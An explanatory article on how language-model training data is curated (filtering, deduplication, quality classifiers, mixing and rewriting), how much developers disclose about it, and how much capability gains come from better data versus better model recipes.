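# Training Data Curation in Language Models: Effects on Capability, Robustness and Values, and the Case for Disclosure

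## What training data curation is and who decides it

Training data curation is turning collected text into the documents a language model learns from. (Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) Curators pick sources, filter out documents, remove duplicates, decide how much weight to give each kind of text, and sometimes have another model rewrite a page. Most curators work for the company or laboratory that builds the model, and most companies disclose little about their choices.

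The choices matter because of how training works. A model takes in text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, training lowers the sum

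$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over every position t in the training set. A false sentence enters that sum on the same terms as a true one, and an advertisement on the same terms as a physics paper. A developer who wants a model to know more physics and sound less like an advertisement can add documents, drop them, or show some of them several times.

### The stages of training

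Developers train language models in stages and change the text from one stage to the next. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 has published the whole process. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Three quarters of those tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Academic PDFs supplied about 14 percent, computer code 7 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

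Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, is much shorter and uses text chosen to build particular skills. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, plus another 50 or 100 billion to train the models to handle long inputs. Well over half of the first 100 billion was synthetic, mostly text that other models had written or rewritten, such as maths problems with solutions, quiz questions and worked reasoning. Midtraining has a larger effect than its length suggests. In trial runs, a mix without maths, code or reasoning examples produced a model that scored 27.5 on the team's maths tests. A mix heavy in those subjects, but without question-answering data, produced one that scored 60.8. The second model scored about seven points lower than the first on a set of question-answering tests.

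The result so far is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers give it example conversations to imitate, then pairs of answers, one better than the other, and then rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused most of Ai2's post-training recipe and trained on 2.1 million example conversations and 150,000 pairs. About 300,000 of the conversations drew on WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and a chatbot. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under one percent of the pretraining text.

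### Where someone chooses

Developers start choosing data before they filter any text, when they set up the crawler, a program that downloads web pages. For its PDFs, Ai2 started its crawler from academic sites and paper repositories, had it obey robots.txt (the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages not to visit), and kept it out of paywalled pages. For part of the midtraining text, the team used hand-made lists of sites it considered valuable. Site owners also affect what can be collected. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held, a contributor to Meta's Llama 3 and 4 models, points out that most sites used to admit crawlers so that search engines could index them, but more and more now block them. Developers can also pay for data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists commercially licensed datasets, other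 private datasets, conversations from users who allowed it, and physical texts that the company acquired.

The next step is to extract plain text from each web page, leaving out its menus and code. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method matters by extracting text in three ways, applying the same filters, and training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on each result. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the models trained on text from two dedicated extraction tools scored about 24. The model trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies, which several well-known open training sets had used, scored 20.7.

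Most people probably think of curation as removal. Ai2 dropped spam, adult sites, duplicates and text in languages other than English, and ranked the remaining web pages with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble a reference set. Removing personal information from its PDFs took a different sort of judgement. Ai2 could not delete every document that links a name to an employer, because conference papers do this as well as bank statements. It decided instead to remove types of document not meant for the public. Human annotators identified those types, and two small Google models classified the documents. This step removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs then remaining.

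Developers do not give all the remaining documents equal weight. Ai2 sorted its web pages into 24 topics, trained many tiny models on different mixtures of them, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests. That mixture had far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. The best mixture changed when the team used tests that stressed coding or question answering, so whoever picks the tests has a large influence on the training text. Politics is one of the 24 topics. Its share came from a calculation about test scores, and as far as the published method shows, nobody chose it deliberately. The team also adjusts how often pages appear within each topic. In its illustration, it drops the worst-rated 40 percent of pages and includes the best 5 percent seven times.

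Other companies' models rewrote some of the training data for Ai2's Olmo 3. Ai2 had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and had Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrite maths pages. A suitable set of rewritten maths pages already existed, but its makers had used Meta's Llama models, which brought licence restrictions, so Ai2 made its own version.

The last choices concern the examples used in post-training. For its reasoning models, Ai2 took many answers from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then filtered them. It removed examples with unclear licences, incomplete reasoning or mentions of other developers, as well as examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". That last filter is a decision about which political values an assistant should pick up, even if many people would want it. Somebody had to define the category, and the list of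 filters names no other country's values. Ai2 links to its filter scripts, so critics can check what the rule catches. Another group of people supplies preferences. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions crowd workers, engaged through outside platforms, whose tasks include choosing between answers.

### System prompts and rewards

In public arguments about chatbots, people often blame the training data for behaviour that comes from elsewhere. One common source is the system prompt, the written instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison compared the dated prompts that Anthropic publishes and found that the one for Claude Fable 5.1 had gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics. A user who saw only the refusals could easily conclude that Anthropic had removed lyrics from the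 training data.

A prompt takes effect as soon as the operator edits it, and applies only where the operator includes it. Reversing a decision about pretraining text takes far more time and computation. Training the base model of the larger Olmo 3, for example, took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors. Prompts can still change a model's behavior considerably. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

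A reward is a score for text that the model itself produces. In the simplest case, a program checks whether a maths answer is right, and training makes answers like the correct ones more probable. Ettinger and colleagues show that this can change a model substantially without any new training text. They ran the reward stage of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 2,300 steps instead of 750, reusing the same dataset, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its score on one instruction-following test rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

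Rewards and curation partly overlap. Someone selects the problems on which the model can earn rewards, and the example conversations and preference pairs used in post-training are curated text. The two also interact. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when test questions have leaked into midtraining data, meaningless rewards can raise a model's scores as much as correct ones do. An outsider who could not see the data would attribute the improvement to the rewards.

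Separating the causes requires access to the model at intermediate stages of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how post-training changes six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It could trace the changes stage by stage in three of them, because their developers had released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage.

### What developers publish

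Early developers named their sources. Google trained BERT, its 2018 model, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion tokens, as Held recounts. For GPT-2, OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to and given at least three upvotes. For GPT-3, it used Common Crawl pages that a classifier rated as similar to the GPT-2 set. A reader could see the rule and object, for instance, that it favoured whatever was popular on Reddit, such as news.

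*Training Data Transparency in AI*, a 2023 Hugging Face policy memo by Yacine Jernite, traces a decline in what developers disclose about their training data. In 2019, Google published code that let others rebuild the training set of its T5 models. Gopher in 2021 and PaLM in 2022 came with datasheets and summary statistics, but PaLM 2 in 2023 got a single sentence. OpenAI described its early corpora but withheld all information about pretraining for GPT-4. Meta described the data sources for its first Llama model, but for Llama 2 it published one paragraph and a page of safety and bias analysis, after a copyright lawsuit had brought up its use of a dataset of books.

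Jernite suggests that developers may see their data as a competitive advantage, fear legal exposure, or give documentation a low priority. The Llama sequence fits the legal explanation best, though it is only one case. By 2024, the lack of disclosure had spread to companies that release their model weights. Li and colleagues found that the documentation for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models described the training data coarsely, if at all.

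Anthropic now publishes more than it did in 2023, when Jernite found no public information about Claude's training data. In its 2026 summary, which follows the form for models on the European Union market, Anthropic states that Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, names Common Crawl and the company's own crawler, and describes the kinds of source. Anthropic discloses very little about how it selects data. The summary's entry on illegal content reads "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". In the September system card for Fable 5.1, the company mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Neither the summary nor the card's section on training data explains what the classifiers screen for, what cut-offs they use or how much weight each source gets. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos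 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the same section of the next version's card.

Ai2 publishes nearly everything. For Olmo 3 it released the 9-trillion-token pool of cleaned text, the mix it trained on, the processing code and the intermediate models. It did much the same for five small models in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, with 1,707 checkpoints. According to Ai2, outside researchers have used its earlier releases to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. But the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters and the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion, and both are well behind the leading commercial systems. Much of what outsiders know about curation therefore comes from models considerably weaker than the ones most people use.

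That gap bears on the two main questions about curation. The first is how the choice of text affects a model's abilities, its resistance to misuse and manipulation, and the political and moral positions it tends to take. Experiments on small open models can answer a good part of this question, provided the results hold at larger scale. The second is what follows when outsiders cannot see the choices, and whether a developer or a government could use that secrecy to build its own side of a contested issue into a product that millions of people consult.

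## How filters decide which text a model learns from

Most open training sets are made in much the same way. A program extracts text from web pages, discards pages in the wrong language, applies some hand-written rules, removes near-copies, and keeps the pages that a small model scores highest. DataComp-LM (DCLM), the 2024 project whose test of text extraction was described earlier, is a good example because Li and colleagues tested most of the steps separately. They built a pool of 240 trillion tokens, about 200 billion documents, from everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023. They then trained otherwise identical models on differently filtered versions and compared them on up to 53 tests. Their final training set, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the pool.

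To see what each step does, suppose a hardware shop's website has a 600-word article called "Why does my kettle fur up?" about hard water, limescale and vinegar. A menu, a cookie notice, a column of prices and a footer surround the article.

### Extraction, language and hand-written rules

The first step, text extraction, should leave the 600 words and little else. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes a 15-trillion-token open training set from Hugging Face, reports that Common Crawl's ready-made text keeps too many menus and too much boilerplate. Li and colleagues tested two dedicated extraction tools and chose the one that ran eight times faster.

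Next, a small classifier estimates how likely the text is to be English. FineWeb requires a score of at least 0.65. The kettle article would pass easily, but a page that mixes English with Welsh might fail. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study of whether filtering still helps at large scale, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran DCLM's filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool. The English filter alone kept 28.2 percent.

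The next step applies heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules that DCLM copied from an earlier open dataset called RefinedWeb. One rule requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of very common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which removes text like lists of part numbers. Another filters pages by how much of their text consists of repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the common-word rule alone kept 50.4 percent of the tokens, and the repetition rule alone kept 45.3 percent. The full set of rules, including the English filter, kept 13 percent.

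The kettle article passes because it consists of ordinary sentences, but it might have failed with its menu and prices still attached. FineWeb, for example, drops any page on which at least 67 percent of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, and a long menu could push a short article over that limit. A mistake in extraction can therefore get a good page deleted two steps later.

The odd-looking cut-offs come from both measurement and judgement. Penedo and colleagues collected more than 50 statistics on two sets of pages, one of which had produced better models than the other. Where the sets differed, they picked thresholds that would mostly remove pages from the worse one, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They trained models to test each rule and kept three, which together removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average test score by about one percent. They rejected a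 rule from an older dataset, C4, that deletes every line lacking closing punctuation. It raised the score on one test more than any of C4's other rules did, but it removed around 30 percent of all tokens, which they judged too much.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose a supplier has copied the kettle article to its own site and changed ten words. A program that looks for exact copies would miss it. Deduplication tools therefore compare short overlapping runs of words. If A and B are the sets of five-word runs in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

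$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The sentence "Hard water leaves a white crust inside the kettle" contains five runs of five consecutive words. Changing "the" to "your" alters two of them. The two versions share three of their seven distinct runs, so their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. Changing one word matters much less in a longer text. The 600-word article has 596 runs, and ten scattered changes alter at most 50. If all 50 are altered, the original and the supplier's copy share 546 of 646 distinct runs, a similarity of about 0.85.

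Nobody can calculate this for every pair of documents, since 200 billion documents make about 20 billion trillion pairs. MinHash, a method from 1997, avoids the full calculation by estimating the similarity. A hash function turns each run of words into an effectively random number, and the tool records only the smallest number for each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number across both. The documents share a minimum only if that run appears in both, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate from a short list of numbers.

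FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of that is

$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

This comes to about 5 percent at a similarity of 0.5, 77 percent at 0.75 and 99 percent at 0.85. The tool would almost certainly catch the supplier's copy, but it would keep one of the two pages at random, so it might discard the original. Some curators add a check on the pairs that MinHash finds. For *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web text, the curators computed the exact similarity of each candidate pair and set the limit at 0.8. They removed 113,896 of about 1.08 million documents, or 10.6 percent.

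DCLM-Baseline uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text already processed, instead of MinHash. Li and colleagues compared the two methods, and the resulting models scored within 0.2 points of each other. They chose the Bloom filter because it scales more easily to very large collections.

Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better model, though Penedo and colleagues initially assumed it would. Common Crawl publishes its archive as a series of snapshots, and the same page can appear in many of them. The team worked from the newest of 96 snapshots to the oldest, removing whatever had already appeared. This eliminated up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots, but the model trained on the result was barely better than one trained without deduplication. To find out why, the team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth that had survived and another on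 the discarded text, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the discarded text performed better, and the surviving text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

One plausible reason is that a page that turns up in crawl after crawl is often one that somebody maintains, while much of what appears only once is junk. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. They ended up deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced a better model. If the kettle article stayed online for years, FineWeb may therefore contain it many times, so the choice of deduplication method is partly a decision about how much weight to give long-lived pages.

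### The quality classifier

The last filter in DCLM ranks the remaining pages and keeps the top 10 percent. It ranks them with fastText, a simple and very fast classifier that uses the words in a document and, in DCLM's version, pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. The negative examples were random web pages that had passed the earlier filters. The positive examples, or reference texts, were instructions and answers generated by GPT-4, from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection, and high-scoring posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this choice is unusual because the reference texts are mostly questions and answers, whereas earlier curators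 had used encyclopedias and books.

Training adjusts the classifier until it can tell the two piles apart, so no one has to define quality. The classifier's score for a new page is the estimated probability that the page belongs in the first pile. The kettle article would probably score well because it opens with a question and answers it in plain language, while an equally careful museum catalogue entry might not.

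The choice of reference texts made a large difference. On the scale used in the extraction test, models of 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with DCLM's question-and-answer set as the reference, 37.5 with a mix modelled on GPT-3's reference set, and 35.7 with Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20 percent of pages instead of the top 10 percent lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

Li and colleagues also compared this classifier with other ways of picking pages, using models of 1.4 billion parameters.

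| Method | Which pages it keeps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and deduplication only | All that pass | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages that attract links | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Pages whose content differs from the rest | 27.1 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | Pages whose numerical summary is close to the reference texts | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
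| Perplexity | Pages that a small model, trained on Wikipedia, books and papers, predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages whose words are usually among that model's likeliest guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText | Pages that resemble the question-and-answer set | 30.2 |

Three of the seven methods did worse than no ranking. Links are a poor guide to useful training text, although search engines have long relied on them. The order among the best few is less certain, because they are about a point apart and the team could not run enough repeats to measure chance variation. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality had only limited value for picking good training text.

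The classifier could also have succeeded by selecting pages that contained the test questions. To check, the team removed passages that overlapped with two of the tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and retrained the model. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions do not seem to explain the classifier's success.

The whole pipeline kept 2.1 percent of the tokens in the sample that Mohri and colleagues filtered. Since 28.2 percent had passed the English filter, the pipeline kept about 7 percent of the English text. The 2.1 percent is a little higher than the 1.6 percent kept from the full pool, probably because a small random sample rarely contains both copies of a duplicated page, so deduplication removes less.

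DCLM-Baseline was the best public training set of 2024, but others have since overtaken it. In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues list WebOrganizer, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC and Ai2's data for Olmo 2 as work that built on and improved theirs. Ai2 has since released its larger pool for Olmo 3. The DCLM classifier is still in use. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores pages with it and with classifiers from FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb, a 2025 corpus that starts from FineWeb.

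### Ratings from a language model

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, without reference texts. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as a page met successive criteria. They instructed it to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. Rating all 15 trillion tokens this way would have cost far too much, so they trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's ratings. Running the smaller model on FineWeb still took 6,000 hours of processor time.

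Keeping only pages with a rating of 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens. In a test with models of 1.7 billion parameters, this subset raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering the cut-off to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many. The kettle article teaches some school chemistry, but if it ended by recommending the shop's own descaler, it could easily get either a 2 or a 3, and that one point would decide whether the model trains on it.

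A DCLM score depends on which texts someone chose as references, while a FineWeb-Edu score depends on the wording of a prompt and on how Llama applied it. An advantage of the prompt is that outsiders can read its criteria and dispute them, but the ratings also depend on things the criteria leave out, such as writing style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two Nvidia classifiers gave larger increases. With a cut-off of 3, roughly 5 to 7 percent of the pages changed from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

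Some of that rise may be deserved, since a well-organised page is easier to learn from. The two researchers also doubted Llama's original ratings, so they had people rate 100 pages by the same criteria. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The gap on ordinary pages could be smaller, however, because the researchers chose pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

More recent curators have split the single rating into several. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scored 322 million documents from a version of FineWeb-Edu on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure, and kept the 16.1 percent that were above the median on all three. If the three ratings always agreed, half the documents would have passed, and if they were unrelated, 12.5 percent would have. The actual figure is much closer to the second case, which suggests that a page's rating for accuracy is a weak predictor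 of its rating for structure.

### What the score measures

In *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that the usual explanation of quality classifiers is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, there is too little excellent text to train on, so the classifier finds web pages that resemble it. They trained classifiers with several reference sets, including DCLM's, used each one to filter a large web collection more and more strictly, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the results. As the filtering got stricter, scores on the easier ARC questions generally rose, as expected.

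If the filtered pages resembled the reference texts, the models should also have become better at predicting those texts. But as the filter tightened, prediction improved at first and then got worse for every reference set except the ARC questions. In two cases, a model trained on strictly filtered pages predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

The explanation lies in what a two-pile classifier calculates. Write p_ref(x) for how common a document like x is among the reference texts, and p_web(x) for how common it is on the web. An ideal classifier gives x the score

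$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

This score depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies. Suppose news-like explanations make up 30 percent of the reference texts and 10 percent of the web, while step-by-step answers make up 5 percent of the reference texts and 0.5 percent of the web. The explanations are three times as common in the reference set as on the web and score 0.75, while the answers are ten times as common and score 0.91. A strict filter will keep the answers and drop the explanations, even though the reference set contains six times as many explanations. The model then gets little practice at predicting a large part of the text it was meant to imitate.

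To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten parts according to the classifier's scores. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The researchers also tried a method that selects web pages to match the reference set as a whole. Compared with the classifier, this method led to better prediction of the reference texts but lower test scores when the reference was a general set of questions and answers. They conclude that the classifier works mainly by removing bad pages, and that it also discards the parts of the reference set that look like ordinary web text. Those parts happen to be less useful for the tests.

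These models were small, and the size of the effect could differ in large ones. But the argument about ratios does not depend on model size, because the filter selects the same pages regardless of which model is trained on them.

Another of their experiments tested whether the classifier's rankings reflect "quality". They reasoned that a model trained on cleaner text should sometimes predict even messy text better than a model trained on the messy text, because it learns more efficiently. When they created messy text by scrambling the words of some documents, this mostly happened, but it did not happen consistently with the classifier's rankings. Models trained on pages with middling scores even predicted the top 5 percent of pages better than models trained on that top 5 percent, possibly because middling pages are more varied.

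Classifiers can also pick up accidental features of the reference set. One set contained mostly short texts, and the classifier trained on it gave short pages higher scores. Removing the shortest reference texts did not fix this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers made the negative examples short as well.

"Quality" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for test scores. Whether a page is true, well written or important matters only as far as it affects the score. Quality also depends on which tests are used. Nait Saada and colleagues found no reference set that was best on all of them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline were weaker at code and maths because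 the team had concentrated on language understanding. When a developer reports training on "high-quality data", it makes sense to ask what the classifier compared the data with and which tests the developer hoped to improve.

### Weighting and rewriting

After filtering, the developer still has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Developers traditionally added sources with a good reputation. Li and colleagues tested a mixture of two thirds web text and one third Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. Replacing a third of the web text with these sources raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from C4, an older and more lightly filtered dataset, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when it came from DCLM-Baseline. In these tests, the added sources no longer helped once the web text was good enough.

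That result holds for an average over tests of language understanding. Li and colleagues still added code and maths datasets for their largest training run, which was meant to handle those subjects too. In Ai2's more recent midtraining trials for Olmo 3, the mix heavy in maths, code and reasoning more than doubled the maths score but did somewhat worse on question answering. Changing the mixture usually improves some abilities and weakens others, which a single average can hide.

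Rewriting goes further because it changes the words. A developer might have a model turn the kettle article into an encyclopedia entry, or into a quiz question about calcium carbonate with a worked answer. The facts would stay roughly the same, but the training text would have the rewriting model's phrasing and possibly its mistakes. The rewrite would probably drop the advertisement for descaler, and might also drop the shopkeeper's warning about one brand of kettle.

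It is hard to tell how much of a model's improvement comes from rewriting. Much of the midtraining text for Olmo 3 came from other models, so rewriting probably contributed to that jump in maths. But the trial changed both subject matter and style, so their effects cannot be separated. Higher classifier scores are no substitute for a proper comparison, because in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment the rewritten pages scored higher without containing any new information. They note that earlier projects rewrote pages only after filtering them. A developer who rewrote first would let in some pages the filter was meant to exclude.

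## How much capability comes from better data

A gain of two or three points on a test is hard to judge by itself. Researchers who want to compare better data with better model design, or with simply buying more processors, convert such gains into training compute. They count compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and ask how many times more the older method would need to match the newer one. The answer is the compute multiplier:

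$$m(s) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

Here C_old(s) and C_new(s) are the FLOPs that the old and new methods need to reach a score of s. Suppose a model trained on an old corpus scores 50 on some test after 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and an otherwise identical model trained on a newer corpus reaches 50 after 2 × 10¹⁸. The newer corpus has a multiplier of 4, so switching to it improves the score as much as quadrupling the training compute would.

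The ratio may differ at another score. If reaching a score of 60 takes 10²⁰ FLOPs on the old corpus and 10¹⁹ on the new one, the multiplier there is 10. Quoting a multiplier without the scale at which it was measured can mislead readers badly, and this causes many of the disagreements below.

### Old recipes on new data, and the reverse

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model recipes (the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and so on). They took a published recipe and a public corpus from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two at several budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The recipes range from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, chosen by Reddit upvotes much as GPT-2's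 training text was. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages improve a model.

The models were ranked by their scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Ranking them by how well each predicts some fixed text would not have worked, because the training sets differed and a model has an advantage on text like its training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and six years of better recipes gave 3.7, so data contributed 3.24 times as much by this measure.

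Patel and Han also give yearly rates, which allow a check.

| What improves | Gain per year | Compounded over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 1.51 | 11.9 |
| Model recipe alone | 1.24 | 3.6 |
| Both, if the two gains multiplied | 1.87 | 43 |
| Both, by the joint estimate | 1.57 | 15 |

The top two rows match the headline figures up to rounding, but the bottom row does not fit with them. If the gains multiplied, 12.0 and 3.7 would make about 44, but the joint rate gives only a third of that. If both single figures start from the 2019 baseline, the 2025 recipe would give a gain of only 1.25 times, instead of 3.7, when the 2025 data is already in use, and the data would give about 4 times, instead of 12, when the recipe is already in use.

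Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because a formula that adds one number for the corpus and another for the recipe accounts for 88 percent of the variance in test scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a formula can fit well even when the gains overlap. If new data alone adds 10 points to a baseline model, the new recipe alone adds 5, and the two together add 11, then the recipe adds 5 points on old data but only 1 on new data. The best additive formula still accounts for 95 percent of the variance among the four scores.

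The formula also applies to gains measured in points. Gains that add up in points multiply in compute only if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. That assumption is doubtful here, because small models often score near chance for a while and then improve quickly as compute increases. Noise may also explain part of the gap. Patel and Han acknowledge that test scores are noisier than a direct measure of prediction, and they repeated training runs to reduce the noise.

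Data and recipe improvements are independent in the sense that a better corpus seems to help old recipes as well as new ones, and nobody has to redesign a model to benefit from it. But their separate factors, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes, cannot be multiplied to get the combined gain. Averaging over the two orders in which the improvements could be made gives data a factor of about 7 and recipes about 2.1, so data still leads by the same ratio, 3.24.

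### Estimates from the record of real models

A joint rate of 1.57 a year is well below the rate in most forecasts. The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Over six years, threefold a year compounds to a factor of 729, compared with about 15 in Patel and Han's experiment.

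Ho has since revisited the question in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. His best guess is now higher, at about tenfold a year including post-training, but his 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50. Published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1 to 300. He acknowledges weaknesses in his own paper, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods and data at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

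Ho also doubts that these estimates measure new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. He thinks better data accounts for much of the difference, as developers have moved from barely curated web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3 percent of the compute used to train the original.

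One difficulty with this explanation is that Ho's 2024 paper judged models by how well they predicted fixed texts. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering can raise test scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary prose, so a measure based on prediction should miss much of the benefit of better filters. Ho himself is "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up", and notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

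His other explanation is that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. For this he relies mainly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They took a small modern model and undid its improvements one at a time, such as the way it encodes word order or the optimiser that adjusts its parameters. Most were worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together with the gain from moving to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they should have given a factor of 21.7. The measured combined effect was 7.9, about a third of that. Patel and Han's figures show a similar shortfall, though the two experiments varied different things.

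The team then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The gap widened as the models got better. To reach a fairly poor level of prediction, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352.

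Gundlach and colleagues add a factor of 3.7 for a change in how developers divide compute between model size and amount of training text. Developers had followed an influential 2020 analysis and built models that were too large for the amount of text. The "Chinchilla" paper of 2022 showed that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The whole reconstruction comes to a factor of 3,360, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

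Data could account for more than the other 12 percent. Gundlach and colleagues tested no datasets, and they left data out of the reconstruction because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. Their total falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and they name data selection as a possible explanation for the gap. The factor of 352 is also uncertain, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and, according to Ho, the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

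The two experiments also cover different periods. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their period excludes the switch to transformers, the biggest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The Chinchilla correction falls within their period, but it matters most for training runs that use far more compute than theirs. Better data could easily have been the main source of progress in small models after 2019, even if the transformer was the main source over the longer period. The Chinchilla correction is also partly about data, since following it required collecting much more text.

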